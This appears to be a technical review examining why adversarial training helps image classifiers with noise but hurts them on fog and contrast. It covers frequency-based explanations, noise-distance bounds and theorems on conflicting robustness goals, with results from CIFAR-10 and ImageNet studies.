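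JPEG compression removes most of the apparent benefit of Gaussian augmentation. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the augmentation raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files. This is probably because the network had learned to handle pure noise but had not been trained on noise altered by compression.

The format can even change which network scores higher. In the mildest fog, the standard network led 67.3% to 65.1% in memory but trailed 61.3% to 62.9% on the files. The order also switched at the next two levels of fog and at the three mildest levels of contrast.

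The problem also affects networks that weren't trained on noise. All 16 networks in Feuer and colleagues' table were less accurate on the files than on the images in memory. The drop ranged from almost nothing to 13 points, and was 3.5 points for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem, because its files store the images without further compression.

### What a fair comparison must report

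A fair comparison needs two networks with the same design and training settings, apart from the adversarial perturbations. On the versions of CIFAR-10-C used in each study, the standard network's corruption accuracy was 74.6% in Kireev et al., 76.3% in Ford et al. and 77.3% in Yin et al. The highest and lowest differ by 2.7 points, compared with the 3.7-point gain in the worked example. Kireev and colleagues attribute their differences from Ford's results to a smaller network and different training settings.

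Researchers should report both networks' clean accuracy and their accuracy on every corruption at every severity. Readers can then calculate any of the scores above, including mCE with a different baseline. A paper that reports only mCE should at least name the baseline and give its errors.

The paper should also list the corruptions, since not every group uses the usual 15, and state whether the researchers applied them in memory or used the published files. It should give the norm and radius of the adversarial training and explain how the researchers chose them. If the two networks' clean accuracies differ by more than a point or two, the comparison also needs standard networks with clean accuracy close to the adversarially trained network's.

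## The frequency explanation and its limits

Yin and colleagues explain the uneven results of adversarial training in terms of spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness and color vary across an image. In their account, adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad variation. This makes the network more robust to noise and blur, which mostly affect fine detail, but less robust to fog and low contrast, which mostly affect broad variation. Their CIFAR-10 experiments support each step of the argument, but one also shows that frequency cannot fully explain the results.

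### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. Take one color channel X with d × d pixels, where m counts pixels across and n counts pixels down. The transform assigns a complex number to the wave that completes u cycles across the image and v cycles down it:

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v]=\sum_{m=0}^{d-1}\sum_{n=0}^{d-1} X[m,n]\; e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(um+vn)/d}$$

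The size of this number gives the strength of the stripes, and its angle, the phase, gives their position. At u = v = 0 there are no stripes, and the number is the sum of all the pixel values. One cycle needs at least two pixels, so the finest stripes in a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image complete 16 cycles.

Adding up all the waves restores the image exactly. An image's energy (its squared ℓ2 length) is the sum of the energies of its waves, so we can calculate what share of a corruption's energy lies in fine detail.

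Most of the energy in photographs is in the low frequencies, but fine detail still helps with classification. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy stayed above 30% when the images were just blobs of color, and above 50% when they contained only fine detail that people could hardly see. Standard training does not penalize a network for relying on such detail, even though noise or blur easily destroys it.

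### Where corruptions put their energy

The argument starts from the difference between a corrupted image C(X) and the clean image X. Yin and colleagues averaged the Fourier spectrum of this difference over the CIFAR-10 validation images. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph. Many blurs remove or change fine detail. Fog and contrast corruptions are concentrated in the low frequencies.

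To put a number on this, they passed the difference through a high-pass filter H and calculated the share of energy that remained:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

The filter keeps a block of 27 × 27 frequencies out of 32 × 32, centered on the highest. Noise with equal energy at every frequency would therefore score (27/32)², or about 71%, so "high-frequency" is a relative term here.

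### Which frequencies each network is sensitive to

The next step is to show that adversarial training changes a network's sensitivity. Yin and colleagues did this with Fourier heat maps, which show a network's error when a single wave is added to the image. For each frequency, they took a wave pattern U of ℓ2 length 1 and computed:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U$$

Here v is the size of the perturbation and r is +1 or −1 at random. They perturbed each color channel independently, measured the error rate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and colored the point for that frequency by its error rate. They set v to 4, far above the usual ℓ2 training radius of 0.5.

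The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. The ImageNet heat maps showed the same pattern for Gaussian augmentation, but that comparison did not include an adversarially trained network.

A second test used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies and scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 8. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies (a 3 × 3 block), the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the standard network.

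### Filters in front of the network

If frequency explains the pattern, removing fine detail without adversarial training should produce similar gains and losses. Yin and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network behind a low-pass filter that kept the lowest 15 × 15 frequencies, and another behind a high-pass filter that removed only the very lowest ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

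| Test images | Standard | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| *Average of all 15 corruptions* | 77.3 | 83.0 | 67.5 |

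The low-pass filter reproduces the pattern, with gains on noise, blur and pixelation and losses on fog and contrast. Its average of 83.0% is higher than the 81.0% from adversarial training, and it reduces clean accuracy less. The high-pass filter lowers accuracy on everything, but much more on noise than on fog. On ImageNet, however, a similar filter raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%.

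The frequency explanation fits noise less well. The low-pass filter removes about 78% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies, but it raises accuracy on shot noise by only 6.7 points, compared with 15.0 for adversarial training. Adversarial training probably also makes the network less sensitive to noise at the frequencies it still uses.

Yin and colleagues then plotted each corruption's high-frequency share against the change in accuracy relative to the standard network, and fitted a line for each training method. For adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass filter, accuracy rose on corruptions with a large high-frequency share and fell on those with a small one.

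### The fog-noise counterexample

If only a corruption's frequencies mattered, training on low-frequency noise should help with low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", a sum of waves whose random strengths are scaled to give the noise the same average spectrum as the benchmark's fog corruption. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise and tested it on the fog corruption itself.

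| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (% accuracy) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise (% accuracy) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise lowered accuracy on fog at every severity, and by 28 points at the highest. The heat map showed that the network had become more robust to single low-frequency waves, but this robustness did not carry over to fog.

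Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are different because they carry so much of a photograph's information. A network can learn to classify well without fine detail, but not without broad shapes. Another likely reason is that the average spectrum leaves out phase. It records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up with one another or with the picture, so fog noise can match the spectrum of fog without resembling fog.

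A later experiment supports the second reason. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, took a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and trained it further on images with altered contrast, which is also a low-frequency change but preserves the structure of the picture. The network improved on fog, frost and brightness without losing clean accuracy. It also improved on some kinds of noise but got worse on blur, which a simple tradeoff between high and low frequencies would not predict.

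AutoAugment, which had the best average in Yin and colleagues' comparison, also avoids most of the tradeoff. They removed its brightness and contrast transformations so that the network would not train on the test corruptions. AutoAugment still raised accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 95.3%, on fog from 90.0% to 94.6% and on shot noise from 67.7% to 78.3%. It did worse than standard training on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation. Its heat map still shows less robustness than the standard network at some frequencies, so Yin and colleagues do not consider it strictly better.

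### Changing the frequency bias directly

Adversarial training changes many things about a network at once. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, tried to change only the network's frequency bias. They used the Jacobian, here the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, as a map of how strongly each pixel affects the loss. If the map varies slowly across the image, the network is relying on low frequencies.

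They took the Fourier transform of the Jacobian and reduced it to one score. For a single row of magnitudes M₁ to M_l, ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest, the score is:

$$B_{\text{low}} = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

The exponents α fall in even steps from 1 to −1. They add up to zero, so doubling every magnitude leaves the score unchanged and only the balance of frequencies matters. The full score adds up the results for all rows and columns. Training then minimizes the usual classification loss together with a term for this score:

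$$L_{\text{cls}} - \lambda \log B_{\text{low}}$$

A positive λ pushes the network toward low frequencies, and a negative λ toward high ones. Chan and colleagues applied this to standard training and to one-step adversarial training (ℓ∞ radius 8/255) on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of their accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
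| Standard | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 59.6 | 48.7 |
| Standard, pushed low | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| One-step adversarial, pushed high | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 73.7 | 69.4 |
| One-step adversarial, pushed low | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| PGD adversarial | 79.3 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 76.2 | 75.2 |

Pushing the adversarially trained network toward high frequencies raised its accuracy on fog and contrast and lowered it on noise. Pushing it toward low frequencies did the reverse. This is the most direct evidence for the frequency explanation, but repeated runs of one-step training differed by several points. Pushing that network toward low frequencies also lowered its clean accuracy by almost five points, which could account for most of the loss on fog. The same change raised its accuracy against PGD attacks from almost zero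 to 46.3%, so the networks with and without it differ in much more than their frequency bias.

The two standard networks allow a fairer comparison because they have the same clean accuracy. The push toward low frequencies raised accuracy by about five points on noise, lowered it by less than two on contrast, and hardly changed it on fog. Neither network classified any images correctly under a PGD attack. A moderate shift toward low frequencies can therefore improve accuracy on noise without making a network robust to attack or causing the large accuracy losses that come with adversarial training.

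Saikia and colleagues instead penalized large differences between neighboring values in the output of the network's first layer. They applied this penalty to ImageNet networks trained with AugMix, which blends several random transformations of each image. The penalty reduced errors on noise and blur but increased them on fog, contrast and brightness. It lowered the average corruption error on 100 classes from 40.9% to 35.9% and raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%.

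They then averaged the predictions of two networks, one trained with this penalty plus Gaussian noise and blur, and the other with contrast changes. The pair had a corruption error of 25.9% and a clean error of 11.7%, compared with 29.0% and 11.0% for two networks that were each trained on noise, blur and contrast without the penalty. Gaussian noise and contrast are both test corruptions, so these average corruption errors are too favorable. Still, the result suggests that combining networks with opposite biases can avoid part of the tradeoff.

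### Measurements on ImageNet

There is also evidence for a shift toward low frequencies in larger images. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured frequency bias by blurring ImageNet photographs with a low-pass filter, then letting more detail through. For each photograph that a network classifies correctly when clean, they recorded the narrowest filter bandwidth at which it still gave the right answer. The average of these bandwidths is the network's frequency bias, and a lower value means the network needs less fine detail.

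Adversarial training lowered this value for every design compared. It fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for a ResNet-50 and from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. But the value is a poor guide to robustness across designs. Swin-L, a large transformer, scored 24.9 without adversarial training, the same as an adversarially trained ResNet-101. The ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C also worsened from 76.7 to 84.7 with adversarial training, even though the network needed less detail.

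The explanation also has to account for how adversarial training causes the shift. Training on high-frequency noise could teach a network to ignore high frequencies, but adversarial perturbations are not always high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against the standard CIFAR-10 network contained much more fine detail than photographs do, while those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum like that of natural images. An attacker uses whatever frequencies the network is sensitive to, so removing fine detail with JPEG compression is not a reliable defense.

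The frequencies to which a standard network is most sensitive also depend on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to examine which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training shifted the most influential frequencies from high to low. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated their sensitivity there further. Shrinking the images or using a different network design did not change this pattern.

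Maiya and colleagues also trained networks with attacks restricted to chosen frequencies. Training against low-frequency attacks protected against them, which Maiya's group says contradicts Yin and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Yin and colleagues' network trained on fog noise also became more robust to low-frequency waves but failed on fog itself, and Maiya's group did not test common corruptions.

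These results make it harder to apply the CIFAR-10 explanation to ImageNet. The losses on fog and contrast are much larger on ImageNet, even though standard networks there already depend less on high frequencies.

### Cause or by-product

A network's frequency bias might also be a side effect of whatever makes it robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, a form of training that makes them somewhat more robust to attack. They estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the share of successful attacks' energy that fell in that band. Adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.98 with reliance on a middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image.

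The researchers then created these biases by scrambling the phase of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Networks pushed toward the middle band became less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Networks pushed toward low frequencies became slightly more robust at best, although they had shifted much further toward those frequencies than the brain-matched networks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. They tested attacks on networks without adversarial training, so their experiments don't directly test the explanation for fog and noise. But the results show that a strong correlation between frequency and robustness can be misleading.

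Recent work also finds that frequency bias alone has limited effects. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), training a CIFAR-10 network to favor low-frequency signals raised corruption accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6. The method helped most with blur. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) examined frequency bias alongside other proposed explanations, such as a preference for texture over shape. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites that study as evidence that several such explanations fail when tested on many networks.

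Researchers still use Yin and colleagues' grouping of corruptions. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trains a vision transformer without labels, starting with low-frequency versions of the images. The network was more robust to brightness, contrast, fog and frost, and the paper infers from this that the network relies more on high frequencies. That inference assumes the frequency explanation is correct, so the result cannot count as evidence for it.

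### How well frequency predicts gains and losses

Chan and colleagues also calculated their low-frequency score for each of 19 corruptions, so the explanation can be checked against their accuracies. Under PGD adversarial training, accuracy generally fell more on corruptions with higher scores. The rank correlation between the score and the loss in accuracy is about 0.85, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.

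Adversarial training helps most on the corruptions where the standard network is least accurate, and this much simpler rule predicts its effect almost as well as frequency does. The rank correlation between the standard network's accuracy on a corruption and the accuracy lost to adversarial training is about 0.83. Contrast is the main exception to the simpler rule that frequency can explain. The standard network's accuracy on contrast was unremarkable, at 75.1%, but adversarial training lowered it by 33.9 points, the largest loss for any corruption.

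Frequency is a poor predictor of how adversarial training affects corruptions in the middle of the range. Glass blur, defocus blur and spatter have similar scores, but adversarial training gained 23 points on glass blur and lost about six on each of the others. Frequency also doesn't explain why the loss was larger on fog than on brightness. Both have very high low-frequency scores, but the loss was 29.9 points on fog and 15.6 points on brightness, which is close to the 13.8-point loss on clean images.

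The contrast corruption may need a different explanation. It moves every pixel toward the image's average value X̄ by the same fraction, so apart from clipping, the change is:

$$C(X)-X = -(1-c)\,(X-\bar{X}), \qquad 0<c<1$$

Lowering contrast weakens every frequency in the image by the same proportion, including those that carry fine detail. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A network that ignores small differences between pixels might therefore fail on low-contrast images whatever frequencies it relies on. That would also explain why brightening an image does little harm, since it mostly preserves those differences. The experiments above do not show how much of the lost accuracy comes from ignoring small differences and how much from relying more on low frequencies.

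The explanation is also better at ranking corruptions than at predicting whether adversarial training will help with any of them. Saikia and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50, like the one Rusak's group tested, did worse than a standard network even on noise, where the explanation predicts a gain. The adversarially trained network's error on Gaussian noise was 91% of AlexNet's, compared with 80% for the standard network, and it did better than the standard network only on glass blur and pixelation. Its error on clean images was 46.2%, compared with 23.9% for the standard network, and a shift in frequency bias alone does not show how large that increase will be.

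## When theory links two kinds of robustness and when it sets them in conflict

In theory, adversarial training should help with random noise, because a classifier that makes fewer errors on noisy images usually has its nearest errors further from the clean image, but this argument does not apply to fog. Other theorems describe simple datasets on which a model that is robust to one kind of change must do badly under another. Most concern changes that an attacker chooses, and none of those below proves that adversarial training must lower accuracy on common corruptions.

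### Errors in noise and the nearest error

A linear classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary. Suppose a clean image x₀ lies on the correct side, at distance d from the boundary. Gaussian noise of scale σ moves the image in every direction at once, but only the movement at right angles to the boundary can change the label. However many pixels the image has, that movement is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the probability that it carries the image across the boundary:

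$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and multiplying 2.33 by σ = 0.1 gives the distance of 0.23 that Ford and colleagues calculated. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, 24 times that distance. In three dimensions it would be only 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

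The formula also implies that a linear classifier with no adversarial examples within the common ℓ2 radius of 0.5 misclassifies at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million, of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise scale that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for standard networks and networks trained with Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both increased the tolerable noise and the distance to the nearest error, but augmentation increased noise tolerance more and distance less than adversarial training did. The adversarially trained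 network fell furthest from the line because its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts from its noise tolerance.

Individual images can differ more from the formula. On one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

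Ford's group also tested several published ImageNet defenses that hid the gradient from attackers without removing the errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test could have exposed the flaw with little computation.

### A bound for every classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends the argument to classifiers with curved boundaries. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ, assumed to be below one half, be the share of noisy copies of x₀ that fall in E. For a random noisy copy x and any distance r:

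$$P\left[\,d(x,E)\le r\,\right] \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Among all error sets with the same μ, those with a flat boundary have the fewest noisy copies within a distance r, and for them the two sides of the inequality are equal. At r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. The linear formula gives the same distance.

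The theorem holds for every classifier, but it concerns distances from noisy images, whereas adversarial training protects the area around clean ones. A classifier could be right everywhere within distance 1 of a clean image and wrong everywhere else. It would withstand every ℓ2 attack of radius 1 but still misclassify almost every noisy copy at distance 5.5. So the theorem alone does not guarantee that adversarial training helps with noise.

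Experiments provide evidence that real networks behave differently. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy to estimate its distance to the nearest error. The median distances for all five networks were close to the bound. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the distance from noisy images to errors mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

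The exception is the adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists attacks by rounding pixels but does worse on noisy images than a standard network. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the rounding to first-layer filters that respond only when a pixel exceeds about 0.3 or 0.7. Because of these thresholds, the network's output barely changes near a clean image and then changes abruptly, unlike a linear model's. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 16% of the black pixels past the lower threshold.

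### Why the argument covers noise but not fog

Gaussian noise is equally likely to move an image in any direction, so a classifier's error rate under noise measures how much of the space around the image it gets wrong. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, that amount depends on the image's distance from the boundary. Fog moves an image in a few particular directions, so accuracy in fog depends on how the classifier behaves in those directions.

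A linear classifier shows the difference. Suppose a corruption adds a fixed change v to the image, at an angle φ to the most harmful direction. It causes an error when:

$$\lVert v\rVert \cos\varphi > d$$

The most severe fog on CIFAR-10 changes an image by a vector with an average length of 10.2. If adversarial training has moved the nearest error to a distance of 0.5, a change of length 10.2 still causes an error whenever cos φ exceeds 0.05, where φ is the angle between the change and the harmful direction. For a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, cos φ is typically about 0.02, so a slight alignment with the harmful direction is enough for the fog to cause an error.

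Adversarial training changes d and, by turning the boundary, also changes φ. Yin and colleagues' heat maps showed more errors at the very lowest frequencies after adversarial training, which suggests that it can turn the boundary in a direction that makes errors on fog more likely. In that case, a larger distance to the nearest error does not ensure better accuracy.

### The penalty on a linear model's weights

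Linear regression shows exactly how adversarial training changes what a model relies on. The model predicts a number y from features x as θᵀx, where θ is a list of weights, and its residual is y − θᵀx. An attacker may add any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, bound the attacked residual in two steps:

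$$\left|y-\theta^\top(x+\delta)\right| \;\le\; \left|y-\theta^\top x\right| + \left|\theta^\top\delta\right| \;\le\; \left|y-\theta^\top x\right| + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The first step is the triangle inequality and the second is Hölder's inequality. The attacker can reach the bound by matching δ to the weights and choosing the sign that enlarges the residual. Adversarial training with squared error therefore minimizes the average of:

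$$\left(\left|y-\theta^\top x\right| + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2$$

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Against an ℓ2 attacker, it is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and against an ℓ1 attacker, ε times the largest absolute weight.

A feature with a weak signal needs a large weight to affect the prediction, so the penalty discourages its use even when it is reliable. For Gaussian data, Moayeri and colleagues also calculate the average. If s² is the ordinary mean squared error, the adversarial loss is:

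$$s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\, s + \varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2$$

The following example is only an illustration, with two features standing in for a whole image. Let y be a standard normal number. The low-frequency feature is y plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, and the high-frequency feature is 0.1y plus noise with standard deviation 0.05. Both have the same ratio of signal to noise, so they are equally informative, but the high-frequency signal is ten times weaker. The attacker has an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. (The ℓ2 norm suits this example because a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves ℓ2 lengths, so a limit on pixels is also a limit on frequencies.)

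With unlimited data, standard training gives weights of 0.44 on the low-frequency feature and 4.44 on the high-frequency one, so each supplies half of the predicted signal. Adversarial training gives weights of 0.74 and 0.49, so the low-frequency feature supplies 94% of the signal. The table shows the mean squared errors. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Test inputs | Standard training | Adversarial training |
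|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Attacked, ℓ2 radius 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Random noise on both features (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Random disturbance of the low-frequency feature (standard deviation 1) | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The example reproduces the main pattern seen on CIFAR-10, with a small loss on clean inputs, a large gain in noise and a large loss under a fog-like disturbance. The loss arises because the attacker can swamp the weak feature but can barely affect the strong one, so training never penalizes the model for depending on the strong feature. Neither a shortage of data nor poor optimization causes it, because the weights are the best possible for each objective.

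The example does not explain the losses on low-contrast images. Lowering contrast shrinks both features by the same factor, so it would shrink a linear model's output without changing its sign.

### Pairs of attacks that no classifier can resist

The tradeoff can be much worse when an attacker can choose between two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over the two attacks. With two equally common classes, that means an average error of at least one half.

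They prove that such pairs exist for a simple dataset. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. One attacker can change every feature by up to 2η (an ℓ∞ limit). The other can change any features as long as the absolute changes sum to at most 2 (an ℓ1 limit).

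The proof compares two attacked inputs:

- The ℓ∞ attacker takes an input with label +1 and subtracts 2η from every weak feature. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones now look like those of a −1 input.
- The ℓ1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and reverses its strong feature, a change of exactly 2. The strong feature now points to +1, and the weak ones still look like those of a −1 input.

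The two results have the same distribution, so any label a classifier gives is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%.

Either attack is easy to resist alone. With 3,072 weak features and α = 2, the ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by only 0.07, far too little to reverse the strong feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time, and an ℓ1 attacker can move that sum by only 2 from a typical value of 111.

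Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the spatial attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels (N = 49) and at least 200 features, they estimate that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%, although a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%.

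These conflicts come from the data. The proofs cover every possible classifier, so a larger network or better training would not remove them. The conflicts are less extreme on real images, as the CIFAR-10 results show. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, and rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Worst rotation and shift |
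|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9 | 0.0 | – | 82.5 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | – |
| ℓ∞ attacks, rotations and shifts | 93.1 | 69.6 | – | 75.2 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks slightly improved accuracy under the other two attacks, whereas a strict conflict would have reduced it. Networks trained on two kinds of attack were only a few points less accurate on each than specialized networks, far from the total failure in the theorem.

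Part of even that shortfall comes from training. The networks trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy in training, so they were flexible enough to handle both, but they did not do as well on new images. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners. A model could detect the corners and switch between two specialized networks, which would match the best average accuracy, but training did not find that solution. On MNIST the shortfall was much larger. Separate networks had accuracies of 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but a single network trained on all three had only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. This was partly because the threshold filters masked gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks needed during training.

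The theorem does not carry over to common corruptions, because it relies on attacked inputs from opposite classes looking identical. Suppose a corruption in the same dataset sets the strong feature to 0 and leaves the weak ones unchanged. A classifier could use the strong feature whenever it is not close to 0 and add up the weak ones otherwise. It would keep its accuracy of p₀ under small ℓ∞ attacks on clean inputs and, with α = 2, would correctly classify 97.7% of corrupted inputs. Robustness to both is therefore possible on this dataset, although adversarial training might never find this rule, because its perturbation set contains no inputs with a missing strong feature.

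### Random rotations and shifts

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues make the rotations and shifts random, which brings them closer to common corruptions. Their dataset also has a strong feature, equal to the label with probability p, and many weak ones. Each weak feature has mean 2cy/√d, where c is +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern. A random transformation moves this pattern along by some number of places, much as rotating a picture moves its pixels around the center, and leaves the strong feature where it is. In the supplement, the attacker has an ℓ∞ radius of at most 4/√d, which is enough to reverse the weak features.

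High accuracy on unrotated inputs does not ensure high accuracy on rotated ones in this dataset. For some choice of p and pattern, the best classifier for unrotated inputs has an accuracy of at least 97%, but at most 85% after a rotation. The main theorem then states that if a classifier's accuracy on randomly transformed inputs is at least 1 − η, its adversarial accuracy is at most:

$$1-\frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}$$

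The theorem rules out near-perfect results on both tests but allows good results on both. If p = 0.9, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time both under attack and after a rotation. With the same p, a classifier with 97% accuracy on rotated inputs could reach at most 89.2% under attack. The limit again comes from the data and applies to every classifier, but it is mild when the strong feature is reliable.

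In the experiments, as the radius of adversarial training grew, networks were less likely to keep the same predicted label when an image was rotated or shifted. This happened on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Training with larger random rotations also made networks easier to attack. TRADES, a different method of adversarial training, gave the same pattern.

The harm to rotated images is much smaller when measured by accuracy. The table gives accuracies in percent for one network design on CIFAR-10, with attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

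| Training | Clean | Attacked | Randomly rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Standard, with rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then gradually harder attacks and rotations | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 13 points on clean images but by less than one point on rotated ones. The losses were clearer when Kamath and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Gradually increasing the difficulty raised accuracy over the simple combination by 12 points on clean images, four under attack and nine after rotation, so at least that much of the loss came from the training schedule and not from the data. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C do not include rotations or shifts, so these results are not direct evidence about corruptions such as fog or noise.

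### Backgrounds and other spurious features

A model can also rely on features that only happen to go with the label in its training data, such as water behind a seabird. Moayeri and colleagues study this with the regression penalty derived above. Their features are Gaussian and are either core or spurious. The core features determine y, apart from random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about y once the core features are known. Standard training on unlimited data therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

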